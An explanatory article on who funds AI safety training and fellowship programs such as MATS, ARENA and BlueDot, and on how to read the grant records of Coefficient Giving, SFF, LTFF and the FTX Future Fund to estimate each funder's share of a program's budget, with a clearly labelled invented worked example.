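# Who funds AI safety training and fellowship programs: what the public grant records show

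## Which programs train AI safety researchers, and which funders publish their grants?

AI safety training programs prepare people to work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, as researchers or in government and policy institutes. The best-known programs are free for participants, and several pay them. Philanthropists cover most of the costs. Four grantmakers have published lists of their grants: Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025), the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and the FTX Future Fund, which lasted less than a year. Outsiders can use these lists to estimate each grantmaker's share of a program's funding.

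Nobody has a good total for the field's funding. *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, a 2026 audit of 17 programs, estimates that they have received at least $70 million so far. That figure is probably much too low. One of the 17, the course provider BlueDot Impact, says on its *About us* page that it has raised $71 million alone, about twice the amount listed for it in the audit. The audit found only one program that publishes a full cost per outcome, so the best guide to costs is what the programs offer their applicants.

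### What the money buys

Online courses need the least money per person. BlueDot began in 2021 as reading groups at the University of Cambridge and now runs free courses in AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity, which people take in groups on a shared schedule. Each course takes 25 to 40 hours, according to BlueDot Impact, in one intensive week or part-time over several. More than 10,000 people have taken one, up from 400 in the first AI safety course in 2022. Students need no housing or office, so the main expense is probably staff. BlueDot has a team of 20 and plans to reach 50 within a year. The $71 million it has raised comes to about $7,000 per student, but this badly overstates what a course costs to run, because BlueDot also runs in-person programs, has awarded $12.6 million in grants, and presumably hasn't spent all the money.

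A bootcamp also needs office space, housing and teachers. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, teaches the machine-learning engineering that technical safety research requires. It reports that its summer 2026 round drew 571 applications and that 26 people finished the five-week course in London. ARENA housed them in Canary Wharf and gave them desks at the London Initiative for Safe AI, an office that several safety groups share. A program lead and an operations lead ran the round, with a head teaching assistant and three others who rotated. For an earlier round, ARENA paid for travel and accommodation but gave no stipend. Housing is a constraint because summer demand raises the price of group lodging in London, and this year's participants stayed in rooms without air conditioning, 40 minutes from the office.

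Mentored research fellowships cost much more because they pay people to do research full-time under an established researcher. The largest one discussed here is MATS (now Machine Alignment Transparency and Security, but ML Alignment & Theory Scholars in older grant records). According to MATS's *Summer 2026* page, it planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in that summer's cohort, its biggest yet. For the 12-week cohort that starts in January 2027, MATS's *Frequently asked questions* page lists a stipend of $1,600 a week, or $19,200 in all, plus travel, housing, office space, and lunch and dinner on weekdays. At that rate, stipends for 120 people would total about $2.3 million. Rates vary between cohorts, and for autumn 2026 MATS (2026) offered $5,000 a month, compared with the equivalent of $6,400 a month for the winter.

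The computing power fellows use to train and test AI models, called compute, can cost more than their stipends. In its call for the winter cohort, MATS (2026) caps compute spending at $16,000 a month for each fellow in the technical tracks and $8,000 for the others. At the cap, a technical fellow's compute would cost two and a half times their stipend. It is unclear how many fellows come near the cap.

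MATS tells fellows to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, and it employs research managers who meet most fellows and mentors weekly. Some fellows stay on for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, with a stipend, housing and compute. MATS accepts roughly 80% of those who apply for the extension. One cohort can therefore draw on the budget for more than a year after it arrives, which makes it harder to match a grant to a year's spending.

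Salaries are the main cost of a policy fellowship. The Horizon Fellowship places people with expertise in AI, biotechnology and other technologies in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks in Washington. The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs the program and pays the fellows, while the host office directs their work. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), a careers office repost of the 2027 call, lists a base salary of $130,000 for ordinary fellows, plus $17,000 in place of benefits and $3,000 for professional development. Junior fellows get $78,000 and senior fellows at least $190,000. A job advert, Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Senior Program Associate, Accelerator Fellowship* (2026), puts the 2026 cohort at 35 fellows, the largest so far, on top of more than 80 placed since 2022. If all 35 were ordinary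 fellows on the 2027 terms for a full year, they would cost about $5.3 million, excluding Horizon's own staff.

AI Safety Camp, which began in 2018 and is the oldest program in the audit, runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, a very small fraction of MATS's budget.

### The four funders

The most convenient source for annual totals is a 2026 bulletin on AI safety funders, written for people who seek or give money in the field. It estimates that Coefficient Giving gave about $400 million in 2025, SFF about $35 million and LTFF about $3 million. The compiler worked from public information, describes many of the numbers as best guesses, and warns that some money may be counted under two funders.

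**Coefficient Giving** mainly spends the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator founded in 2007, and Good Ventures, the foundation the couple started in 2011. It is still active and growing, and the bulletin's forecast for its AI safety funding in 2026 is about $1 billion. Its staff usually find grants through their own research, though it also takes applications. The $400 million is the sum of public grants from two of its funds, so it leaves out any grant that Coefficient Giving chose not to publish. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025) lists a training grant to ARENA under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", so a reader who looked only for grants to technical AI research could miss it.

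**The Survival and Flourishing Fund**, active since 2019, recommends grants to wealthy donors, chiefly Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) explains its unusual method, the S-Process. Twelve evaluators each estimated how much good additional money would do at each applicant, and revised those estimates as they talked. Tallinn made similar estimates of the value of deferring to each evaluator. Software combined the two sets of estimates into proposed grants, which Tallinn could adjust. The evaluators were split into three groups, and a program's funding could come entirely from one of them. All of AI Safety Camp's $200,000 came from the three-member "Freedom Track", and all of MATS's $289,000 came from the six-member "Main Track".

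SFF recommended $34.33 million in that round, which is evidently the source of the bulletin's $35 million. That total overstates the money paid for AI safety. About $9.7 million of it was matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if the recipient raises money elsewhere, and it also covers work outside AI, such as $1.5 million for the DNA-screening project SecureDNA. The scale has held fairly steady. SFF expected to distribute $21.29 million from its round for the second half of 2023, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, and it estimates $20 million to $40 million for 2026.

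**The Long-Term Future Fund** (LTFF) pooled donations from the public, and its managers chose among applications. It started in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism and specialized in grants of roughly $5,000 to $200,000 for individuals, independent researchers and new projects. The bulletin's $3 million is the least certain of the three totals, since LTFF had not published a payout report for a long time, and earlier years were higher. Grants of this size can pay for one person's training or help a small program through a year, but they could not fund a MATS cohort. EA Funds, which ran LTFF, closed it in 2026 and opened a successor, which seems to fill a similar niche. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* describes typical grants of $10,000 to $150,000 for early-stage work and lists training for researchers among the things the fund supports.

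**The FTX Future Fund** gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It launched publicly in February 2022 and ended when the exchange went bankrupt that November, so it has no annual total to compare with the others. By the middle of the year, it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, including 76 for AI worth $20 million (FTX Future Fund, 2022). It was testing several ways of choosing them. Staff picked 25 grants worth $73 million. An open call drew more than 1,700 applications and led to 69 awards worth about $26 million. People outside the fund, more than 100 of whom had discretionary budgets, recommended another $31 million in funding. Their recommendations included up to $490,000 for ML Safety Scholars, a nine-week summer training program for up to 100 students.

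### Money that passes through other hands

The recipient named in a grant record is not always the group that spends the money. Many small programs are not legal entities and cannot easily hold money themselves, so a fiscal sponsor, which is a registered charity, receives and administers it for them. In SFF's 2025 table, the $200,000 for AI Safety Camp goes to a charity called Ashgro, Inc. Ashgro receives money for several other projects in the same round, so a total by receiving charity would combine the camp's funding with that of unrelated groups. According to the audit of 17 programs, the camp has never held a grant from a major funder, which seems inconsistent with SFF's table unless SFF does not count as major.

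A regrant is money that one grantmaker receives from another and passes on. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund gave $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, for Longview's own grantmaking. If Longview had then given $1 million of that to a training program, the program would have listed Longview as its funder, although the original donor was FTX. Anyone who added up both funders' grant lists would have counted the $1 million twice.

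The Future Fund also used "regrantors" for outside people with discretionary budgets. They recommended grants, which the fund screened and usually approved within 72 hours. The money didn't pass through a second grantmaker, so for tracing donors these were ordinary FTX grants.

### Why the shares matter

The funder share is one funder's payments divided by all of a program's income over the same period, and it measures how exposed the program is to losing that funder. A program that gets nine-tenths of its income from one donor can lose its staff and its next cohort if that donor stops giving. A program with three equal donors would be in trouble if it lost one, but could probably run a smaller cohort while it looked for a replacement. Field-wide totals are a poor substitute for the funder share, because a particular program may get little from Coefficient Giving and a lot from Tallinn, even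 though Coefficient Giving gave more than ten times as much as SFF in 2025.

People also cite these shares in an argument about effective altruism, a philosophy and social movement that asks people to put their money and careers where evidence and reasoning suggest they will do the most good. Its adherents have given heavily to global health, animal welfare and reducing risks that could end or permanently damage civilization. Many of them rank advanced AI near the top of those risks.

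Some of the four funders have clear links to effective altruism. LTFF began inside one of the movement's central organizations, and by mid-2022 the FTX Future Fund had put $34 million into effective altruism as a cause in its own right, more than into any other area. Whether AI safety training still depends on such money is debated, partly because critics use the connection to characterize the programs. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* introduces Horizon by its "extensive ties" to the movement, then discusses the policies its fellows have worked on. Grant records can be used to check the financial part of such a claim, but they don't show what the fellows believe.

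## What do the four grant databases record and withhold?

The four funders' databases mostly list awards, the amounts announced for each grant, which may cover several years. Payments to programs are harder to find, and none of the funders publishes a running account of them. A program can receive less than its listed award if it misses a condition of the grant, and occasionally it receives more. The databases also leave out some grants, and only LTFF seems to have published figures for how much its database omits.

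### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving, when it was called Open Philanthropy, kept a public table with five fields: grant title, organization, focus area, amount and date. One row lists a $660,000 grant to MATS Research, titled "MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses", under the focus area "Potential Risks from Advanced AI".

Some rows are incomplete. A grant to the University of Texas at Austin for research on AI safety and computational complexity has no amount, so it counts as zero in any total of the column. Another row, for $20,000 in hackathon prizes, has no organization. The focus area can also mislead, as with the ARENA grant. A second grant to the University of Texas at Austin, $885,000 for AI safety research, is listed under "Global Catastrophic Risks".

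The amount listed in an entry covers everything in the title, without a breakdown. Training for Good received $461,069 for "Operating Costs and EU Tech Policy Fellowship", and the row doesn't show how much was for the fellowship. An entry can also combine several grants. According to Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages*, staff sometimes put similar grants on one page, as they did for a fellowship for university organizers.

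The entries usually begin "Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of" because Open Philanthropy chose the grant and somebody else, usually Good Ventures, paid for it. Readers can check these entries against Good Ventures' own list of grants. Good Ventures' *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses* gives the same $660,000 and an award date of December 2024, and it describes the purpose more exactly, as the research expenses of MATS projects in the winter 2024–2025 cohort. The month places the award just before or during that cohort.

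If the two lists gave different amounts for a grant, probably only one organization had revised its entry. Matching amounts are not independent confirmation, because Good Ventures' entry describes Open Philanthropy's recommendation. Neither list proves that the money arrived. Good Ventures' list is also unlikely to help with grants that Coefficient Giving's other donors funded.

It is unclear how much is missing from the database. Open Philanthropy's stated policy was to publish "almost all" of its grants, with exceptions for reasons such as safety. Some pages appeared late because the recipient wanted to announce the grant first or because staff had a backlog. Coefficient Giving appears to have kept the same approach. Its *Public Frequently Asked Questions Institutions* tells recipients that Coefficient Giving adds basic information about all grants to its website by default, usually without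 showing them the text beforehand. It also asks them not to publicize a grant until Coefficient Giving has paid them and confirmed by email that the grant is public. A new entry therefore probably means that at least some of the money has been paid.

Coefficient Giving's privacy policy is more guarded, stating only that "many grants" appear in its funds' databases, with exceptions where publication could endanger someone, such as a person working in a sensitive political or legal environment. The change from "almost all" to "many" may just be legal caution. A free online course or a London bootcamp would rarely need this protection, so for most training programs, recent grants that staff haven't published yet are probably a bigger gap than secret ones.

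Coefficient Giving seems to have relabeled its old entries after changing its name from Open Philanthropy, but without rewriting them. Longterm Wiki's *Lee Foster — LLM Misuse Database* reproduces the entry for a $223,000 grant to build a database of attempts to misuse language models. The entry carries the name of a new fund, "Navigating Transformative AI", but its text still begins "Open Philanthropy recommended" and refers to the old focus area. Some links no longer lead to grant records. Longterm Wiki's *Open Philanthropy AI Grant Database* notes that a link with that label now leads to a general page about the funds, which lists no individual grants. It helps to search under both names when tracing a program's history. Copies like the wiki's are a useful fallback, since it lists more than 2,600 of the organization's grants, though it rounds the amounts.

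### The Long-Term Future Fund

LTFF's fund managers listed grants in payout reports and explained some of their decisions at length. EA Funds later launched a searchable database that includes LTFF grants but gives less detail. According to *EA Funds has a public grants database*, each entry at launch gave the fund, a summary of the project, the grantee and the payout amount. The database covers only public grants.

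*April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists $316,000 in June 2022 for SERI MATS, the earlier name of MATS, which was then an eight-week program. The report covers January 2022 to April 2023. The managers recommended $13.0 million in grants and paid out $12.16 million, but the heading gives $12.6 million and a single payout date of April 1, 2023. The $12.16 million is the best measure of payments. The heading's date doesn't show which year a grant was made, because some of the grants were more than a year old by then.

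Even here, the listed amount was not always what LTFF had paid. The report includes $220,000 for the researcher Alexander Turner, which LTFF had approved but not yet paid. A later report lists $40,680 for Gabriel Mukobi's master's degree at Stanford, but he graduated early and did not need the full amount, so the grant cost LTFF less than the listed figure.

LTFF lets recipients ask for privacy, and its reports give the total amounts of these grants. In the first report, 52 grantees asked that their grants not be reported publicly. They received $1.41 million, about 12% of the money paid. The report by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues covers the next 11 months, to March 2024, during which LTFF paid out $5.36 million. Thirteen grantees, who received $529,819, asked for no public report, and another 25, who received $790,251, are listed anonymously. Readers therefore cannot identify who received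 almost a quarter of the money in that period.

These gaps probably affect the record of funding for individuals more than the record for programs. The withheld grants averaged about $27,000 in the first period and $41,000 in the second, and the anonymous ones averaged about $32,000. Grants of this size would cover one person's stipend or tuition for a while, but the SERI MATS grant was several times larger. One of the missing grants could be much larger than the average, but a program's listed income from LTFF is probably nearly complete. An estimate of LTFF's direct spending on training individuals, based on the public records, would be too low.

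In a discussion of the first report, *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, one commenter suspected that some recipients wanted privacy to avoid a public association with effective altruism, and sympathized with people accepting a small grant early in their careers. Linchuan Zhang, the second report's main author, has become slightly more skeptical of anonymous grants. He thinks some people may ask for anonymity simply because having a public funder is annoying, which is understandable but leaves everyone else less informed. At least one of his fellow managers disagreed.

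The database is the more practical source for grants after March 2024 because of the long gap in payout reports. But it covers only public grants, so it can't show how much LTFF withheld.

LTFF's managers announced in August 2026 that they were closing the fund. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that they had other work they considered more valuable, and that many more funders now make grants of this kind than when the fund started. It adds that some of its author's favorite grants, such as those to individuals and companies, created legal risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which houses EA Funds.

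About $3.7 million remained. The managers set aside roughly $2.8 million for existing applicants and similar projects. Much of it is to go through Lightcone Commons, a new platform where donors who want to support the same project split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away, so LTFF's last grants may appear there mixed with other people's money. The other $0.9 million went as a seed grant to EA Funds' successor, the Transformative AI Fund. This is a regrant, so the money could appear in the records a second time when the new fund spends it.

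EA Funds plans to use the same database for the Transformative AI Fund's public grants. It also plans quarterly reports whose totals will include private grants, which the database leaves out.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) combines its rounds since 2019 in one table, with columns for the round, source, organization, amount, receiving charity and purpose. For example, AI Safety Camp's row for 2025 lists Jaan Tallinn as the source, "$90,000 +$110,000‡" as the amount, Ashgro, Inc. as the receiving charity and "General support of AI Safety Camp" as the purpose.

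The table has no exact dates. The round gives the year SFF made the recommendation, and for some years the half or quarter, but the money may arrive the following year. SFF began adding its 2026 recommendations this fall and warns that the latest ones may not be in the table yet.

**Source** means the donor. In the earliest rounds it is often "SFF DAF", apparently a donor-advised fund (an account at a charity from which a donor recommends gifts), so readers can't tell from those rows whose money it was. Later rows name the donor, usually Tallinn. In the second round of 2020, the Center for Applied Rationality has a separate row for each source: $212,000 from the donor-advised fund, $23,000 from the entrepreneur Jed McCaleb and $19,000 from Tallinn. In other rounds SFF puts two donors in one row. AI Safety Camp's 2026 row lists "$90,000 +$28,000‡ and $137,000" from Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz,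 who joined as a donor that year. The amounts evidently follow the order of the names, so the $137,000 is from Moskovitz.

**Receiving charity** is the legal recipient, often a fiscal sponsor. A few rows have "N/A" or "Pledged" instead, and SFF doesn't explain either label in the table. **Purpose** is nearly always general support. SFF doesn't split the grant between activities, so the table is a poor guide to how much money goes to training at organizations that also do other work.

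The ‡ mark shows a matching pledge. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* sets out the terms. Applicants choose a matching rate between 0.25 and 4 and a deadline for raising the money. After each quarter they can send SFF proof of donations, and once SFF has checked it, the pledging donor pays the match. The amount in the table is a maximum. A program that raises part of the money gets part of the pledge, as long as the payment for a quarter is at least $10,000.

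AI Safety Camp chose a matching rate of 1 and a deadline of March 31, 2026. To collect the full $110,000, it had to raise another $110,000 by then, so its 2025 grant was worth between $90,000 and $200,000. The deadline has passed, but the table still lists the original pledge, so a reader can't tell how much the camp collected.

Other pledges are much harder to claim. The Centre for the Governance of AI has $60,000 plus a pledge of up to $696,000, which pays 25 cents for each dollar from other donors, so it would need to raise about $2.8 million to collect everything. PIBBSS, which runs a research fellowship, has a guaranteed $20,000 and a pledge of $994,000. A reader who ignored the mark would overestimate PIBBSS's grant about fiftyfold if it raised nothing.

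That outcome is unlikely, because the conditions are generous. Gifts from large foundations count, as do small donations. Money that a donor had already promised also counts if it arrives after SFF announces the pledge. Donations from Tallinn, or from organizations he funds, didn't count in a round where he was the donor. Programs with other regular donors can probably claim much of a pledge without finding new ones.

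The ‡ mark has another meaning in at least one older row. A 2024 grant for the Eisenstat Research Directions project has a ‡ beside the names of two charities, but matching pledges didn't begin until 2025. The older ‡ presumably means that the grant was divided between the charities, which SFF marked with § in 2025. The footnote under the table explains only the pledges.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also makes speculation grants, fast payments that it usually deducts from the final recommendation. MATS's $289,000 in 2025 included a $95,000 speculation grant, so adding the two would double-count the $95,000. Sometimes the speculation grant is larger than the recommendation and replaces it. In 2025, SFF announced a recommendation of $289,000 for the Center for AI Safety, which had already received a speculation grant of $433,911. The main table lists only the smaller figure. Across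 the round, these excess payments totaled $0.59 million.

The table and the announcement occasionally differ on pledges. The table lists the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's entire $1,607,000 as a pledge, but the announcement lists only $1,392,000 of it as one. The $215,000 difference equals the institute's speculation grant. It isn't clear whether that part also depended on outside donations.

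SFF warns that some recommendations may never become grants, because Tallinn may find them too difficult or time-consuming to complete. It also expects some details to change, and a few have changed since the 2025 announcement. For example, the current table lists a $101,000 recommendation for a University of Toronto group jointly for Toronto and the University of Michigan. SFF doesn't pay the grants itself and says it generally doesn't track recipients afterwards (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026), so a failed grant could stay in the table for years.

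The 2024 list has two identical $100,000 rows for Jacob Lagerros's work on hardware prototypes, which could be two grants or a mistake. The total that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) announced for the second half of 2023 includes $9.62 million that it attributes to a separate program, Lightspeed Grants, which Tallinn asked SFF to include. The table excludes any grants that donors make without SFF's recommendation.

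### The FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund's list survives in archived copies of its website. The mid-2022 update gives the fullest overview, so grants from the fund's last few months are the most likely to be missing, and the list is unlikely to be corrected now. It is unclear whether the fund also kept some grants private.

The amounts listed are awards, and some, such as the one for ML Safety Scholars, are only maximums. For grants made shortly before the bankruptcy, even a fixed amount is weak evidence that the money was paid.

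Grants that the fund's regrantors recommended count as ordinary FTX grants. True regrants are harder to trace, because the money for Longview Philanthropy appears in FTX's records as a single grant, and only Longview could show which projects eventually received it.

### The four databases compared

| | Coefficient Giving | LTFF | SFF | FTX Future Fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Main fields** | Title, organization, focus area, amount, date | Fund, project summary, grantee, payout amount | Round, donor, organization, amount, receiving charity, purpose | Recipient, purpose, amount |
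| **Meaning of the amount** | Recommended award, sometimes for several grants | Closest to a payment, though some reports include unpaid grants | Recommendation; ‡ marks a conditional maximum | Award, sometimes a ceiling |
| **Timing** | Award date | Month for some grants in the payout reports | Round only | Mostly the first half of 2022 |
| **Known gaps** | Some sensitive or recent grants; total unknown | $1.41M withheld from January 2022 to April 2023; $0.53M withheld and $0.79M anonymous from May 2023 to March 2024 | Unclaimed pledges, failed grants and donors' other giving | Probably the last months before the bankruptcy |
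| **Status in October 2026** | Active, under new fund names | Closing; its successor will use the same database | Active, with 2026 grants still arriving | Defunct; archived copies only |

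## How is a funder's share of a program's budget calculated?

A funder's share of a program's budget can mean either of two ratios, depending on how much the program discloses about its income.

> Funder share = the funder's payments to the program ÷ all of the program's income in the same period
>
> Recorded share = the funder's recorded grants to the program ÷ all recorded grants to the program

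The funder share is the better measure whenever the program's income is public. When it isn't, the recorded share is a fallback that is still useful for comparing funders. If Coefficient Giving's recorded grants to a program are four times SFF's, that ratio stays the same even if other donors are missing from the records. But it doesn't mean that Coefficient Giving pays for 80% of the program, because any missing donors would also be paying for part of it.

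### Which way the recorded share errs

Missing donors make the recorded share too high, because the total is too small. Unpublished grants from the funder itself make it too low. Both errors can affect the same program, and the result depends on whose grants the records cover better. Suppose a funder's true share is *s*, and the records contain a fraction *a* of its money and a fraction *b* of everyone else's. Then:

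> Recorded share = *as* ÷ (*as* + *b*(1 − *s*))

A funder's recorded share is exactly right if the records include the same fraction of its money as of everyone else's, even if half of all the money is missing. If the records include a larger fraction of the funder's money, its recorded share is too high. For example, a funder that supplies 60% of a program's income has a recorded share of 75% if the records include all of its money but only half of everyone else's. Its recorded share is 43% if they include half of its money and all of everyone else's.

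For Coefficient Giving, *a* is probably high, but it is less than 1. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving said it had committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2025, but its database showed only $324.3 million for the whole Navigating Transformative AI Fund. The difference of about 8% is a rough guide to what is missing, since some field-building grants may be listed under another fund. Single omissions can be much larger, such as a $160 million grant to an organization called Resolution, which Coefficient Giving announced in July 2026 but which was missing from the database when Manifund checked.

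Most private donors don't publish a list of their grants, so *b* is usually lower than *a*. The recorded share for a program that Coefficient Giving supports is therefore more likely to be too high than too low, though one large unpublished grant from Coefficient Giving could make it too low.

### Three totals to divide by

A funder's share is the amount it gave divided by the program's total recorded grants, reported income, or spending. Total recorded grants are the easiest of the three to find but the least complete.

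Reported income can come from a US tax return, British accounts or the program itself. The program's disclosures can be the most useful, because they may list actual payments. MATS's *Financial Transparency* page gives the payer, amount and date of nearly every cash donation since 2024, and lists donated compute credits separately. A list like this shows how much of a multi-year award arrived in a given year. But the page covers only donations, so a total based on it would leave out any interest or fees.

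In Britain, charities' accounts normally show income, but small companies can generally leave the profit and loss account out of their public filing, so readers may find only a balance sheet. Some programs have entities in both Britain and the United States. MATS, for example, has a British company whose only member is the American charity. Anyone calculating their combined income would have to subtract payments between the two.

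Spending is a useful denominator when income is unavailable or very uneven. However, dividing by spending overstates each funder's share when the program saves part of its income, and understates it when the program draws down its savings. If a donor pays early, its contribution can exceed 100% of the program's spending.

| Denominator | When to use it | Main errors in the funder's share |
|---|---|---|
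| Recorded grants | The program's income isn't public | Too high if other donors are missing; too low if the funder's own grants are unpublished |
| Reported income | The program has its own accounts or publishes its donations | Too low if the total includes the organization's other work; wrong in either direction if the award and the income use different timing |
| Spending | Income is missing or very uneven | Too high while the program saves; too low while it spends its savings |

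All three leave out most donated labor. The IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements* tells US charities to exclude volunteers' time and other donated services from reported contributions, but to include donated property. If a program's mentors work unpaid, the funder's share is therefore a share of the program's money, which may be much less than the full cost of what the fellows receive.

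### What US tax returns show

Most American charities file an annual return with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The full version, Form 990, is public and shows total revenue and expenses. According to the IRS's *Instructions for Form 990 Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025), charities must also describe their three largest activities and give the expenses of each. If an organization does several kinds of work and a fellowship is one of the three largest, the fellowship's spending may be public even when none of the organization's grants are labeled as fellowship money. This figure excludes general management costs, so dividing a funder's grants by it somewhat overstates the funder's share.

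Small organizations disclose less. A charity must file the full form if it has gross receipts of at least $200,000 or assets of at least $500,000. Below both limits it can use a shorter form, and if its receipts are normally $50,000 or less it can send only a brief electronic notice. A program can also look small because another organization holds its money. MATS filed only the electronic notice for 2023, when the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) was its fiscal sponsor. MATS's income for that year would be in BERI's return, combined with that of other projects.

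The biggest gap in the public records is donors' names. Charities report large contributors to the IRS on an attachment called Schedule B. Under the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule B (Form 990)* (2024), charities can leave names and addresses out of the public copy, which generally still includes the amounts. Charities must generally list contributors who gave at least $5,000 in a year, but those that pass a test of broad public support need only list contributors who gave more than $5,000 and more than 2% of total contributions. If such a charity raised $10 million, a donor who gave $150,000 would not have to be listed.

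Even when contributors' names are missing, dividing the largest contribution by total contributions gives the biggest contributor's share. A contribution whose amount exactly matches a published grant probably came from that grant's funder.

This matching fails when money passes through an intermediary, because Schedule B lists each contributor's total for the year. In 2025, MATS received $3,629,280 from Coefficient Giving and $289,000 from SFF, both through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. If MATS reported both as income for that year, its public Schedule B would probably show one unnamed contributor giving $3,918,280. That figure matches neither funder's records, and a reader could easily mistake it for one donor's gift.

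Other public filings can sometimes supply the missing names. Private foundations file a different return, and their contributors' names are public. Charities that give grants of more than $5,000 to American organizations list them on Schedule I of their own returns, so a payer's return may show a name that the recipient's leaves out. If the money came from a donor-advised fund, however, the name shown will be that of the charity that runs the fund. New charities may also have named early backers when they applied for tax exemption. The IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications* explains that contributors' names are public on those applications, although they usually aren't on annual returns.

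Returns also appear late. The IRS's *Annual exempt organization return* gives the deadline as the 15th day of the fifth month after the charity's financial year ends, with an automatic six-month extension on request. For a calendar-year charity, the 2025 return was due in May 2026, or is due in mid-November with the extension. A donation from January 2025 could take more than 22 months to appear, even if the charity files on time. Many charities also use a financial year that starts in another month, so their totals won't cover the same months as a funder's annual figures.

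Timing causes a more serious problem with multi-year grants. Charities can count income when the money arrives (the cash method) or when they become entitled to it (the accrual method). The IRS's draft *2008 Form 990 Core (Parts VIII through XI) Instructions* (2008) accepted, but did not require, an accounting standard under which a charity reports the present value of a future grant in the year it receives the award. A three-year grant could therefore make income look unusually high in the first year and low in the next two. The return states which method the charity used, and readers should check it before dividing a grant by the year's total income.

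### Counting the grants

The order of these steps matters, because an early mistake carries through to the rest.

1. Search under every name the program has used and every charity that has held its money. In the table of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, AI Safety Camp's 2021 grant went to a charity called Rethink Charity, while its 2025 and 2026 grants went to Ashgro. Searching by charity can also return too much. PIBBSS's charity, Principles of Intelligence, received money in 2026 for PIBBSS itself, but also for a journal and two other research projects.

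2. Remove duplicates and entries that later ones have replaced. The same award may appear in a funder's database and in the records of the foundation that paid it. Matching names aren't enough to identify a duplicate. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has two 2026 rows for a project called AISafety Info, with the same donors and the same charity. The amounts differ, so they are presumably separate grants.

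Grant lists can change after publication, so it also helps to save a dated copy of each one. Manifund found that the 2025 total for one of Coefficient Giving's funds fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million in two weeks, apparently because staff had re-dated or reclassified some grants. In October 2026, SFF withdrew its recommendation to the researcher John Wentworth after he had received an early payment. He no longer appears in that year's list, so someone who relied on it would count his income from SFF as zero.

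3. Spread a multi-year award evenly over its term, or use the actual payments if they are public. The income total has to follow the same timing. If the funder doesn't give a term, the recipient's announcement may. Otherwise, it is safest to calculate the share both ways.

4. Convert foreign currencies at the exchange rate on the award date. With today's rate, an old British grant would change in value whenever the pound moved, and so would every funder's share. Foreign charities that file Form 990 must report in dollars and state the rate they used, so readers can redo the conversion if necessary.

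5. Enter a matching pledge twice, once as zero and once at its full value. The two results are the ends of a range. A midpoint would suggest knowledge that the records don't provide. If the program later reports how much of the pledge it collected, that figure replaces the range.

6. Separate the program's grants from those for the organization's other work. A grant named after the fellowship is easy. A general grant to an organization that runs a fellowship and a research team is harder. One option is to divide it in proportion to what the organization spends on each. Another is to calculate a minimum, using only grants that clearly belong to the program, and a maximum that includes all general support. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, took a similar approach to a related problem. For organizations with several kinds of work, *SFF 2025 funding by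 cause area* estimated a minimum for each cause by counting only the organizations its author felt highly confident about.

7. Count a regrant once, when it reaches the program. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists two grants from Jaan Tallinn to LTFF in 2021, worth about $2.1 million together. If LTFF passed some of this money to a training program, the program's income includes LTFF's grant but not Tallinn's grant to LTFF. Treating the money as Tallinn's answers a different question, about original donors, and requires moving it from one funder to another without changing the total.

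### An invented example

The Example Fellowship does not exist, and all its figures are invented. In its first year:

- Funder A awards it $2 million over two years and pays half each year.
- Funder B gives it $300,000 in grants, and pledges up to $200,000 more if the fellowship raises the same amount elsewhere.
- Private donors give it $500,000, which nobody discloses. These gifts are enough to unlock the whole pledge, if they qualify.

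Funder A's share of the first year's money depends on whether you spread the award, whether you include the undisclosed income, and whether you count the pledge.

| Method | Calculation without the pledge | A's share if the pledge pays nothing | A's share if the pledge pays in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded grants, whole award in year one | $2.0M ÷ $2.3M | 87% | 80% |
| Recorded grants, award spread over two years | $1.0M ÷ $1.3M | 77% | 67% |
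| All income, whole award in year one | $2.0M ÷ $2.8M | 71% | 67% |
| All income, award spread over two years | $1.0M ÷ $1.8M | 56% | 50% |

Funder A supplied between 50% and 56% of the money the fellowship received that year. Copying the amounts directly from the grant databases would put its share at 87%.

The pledge has the opposite effect on the share of Funder B, which made it. B's share of all income is 17% if B pays none of the pledge and 25% if B pays it in full.

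Dividing a funder's yearly payments by income that includes the whole award up front produces worse errors than any in the table. Suppose the fellowship's tax return counts Funder A's whole $2 million award in the first year, and the other donors give the same amounts again in the second. Reported income is then $2.8 million in the first year and $0.8 million in the second, ignoring the pledge and the small discount for future payments. Dividing Funder A's yearly payment of $1 million by these totals gives 36% in the first year and an impossible 125% in the second. Adding the two years together removes the mismatch and gives a share of 56% ($2 million out of $3.6 million). When an award's payment dates are unknown, its full term is usually the best period to measure.

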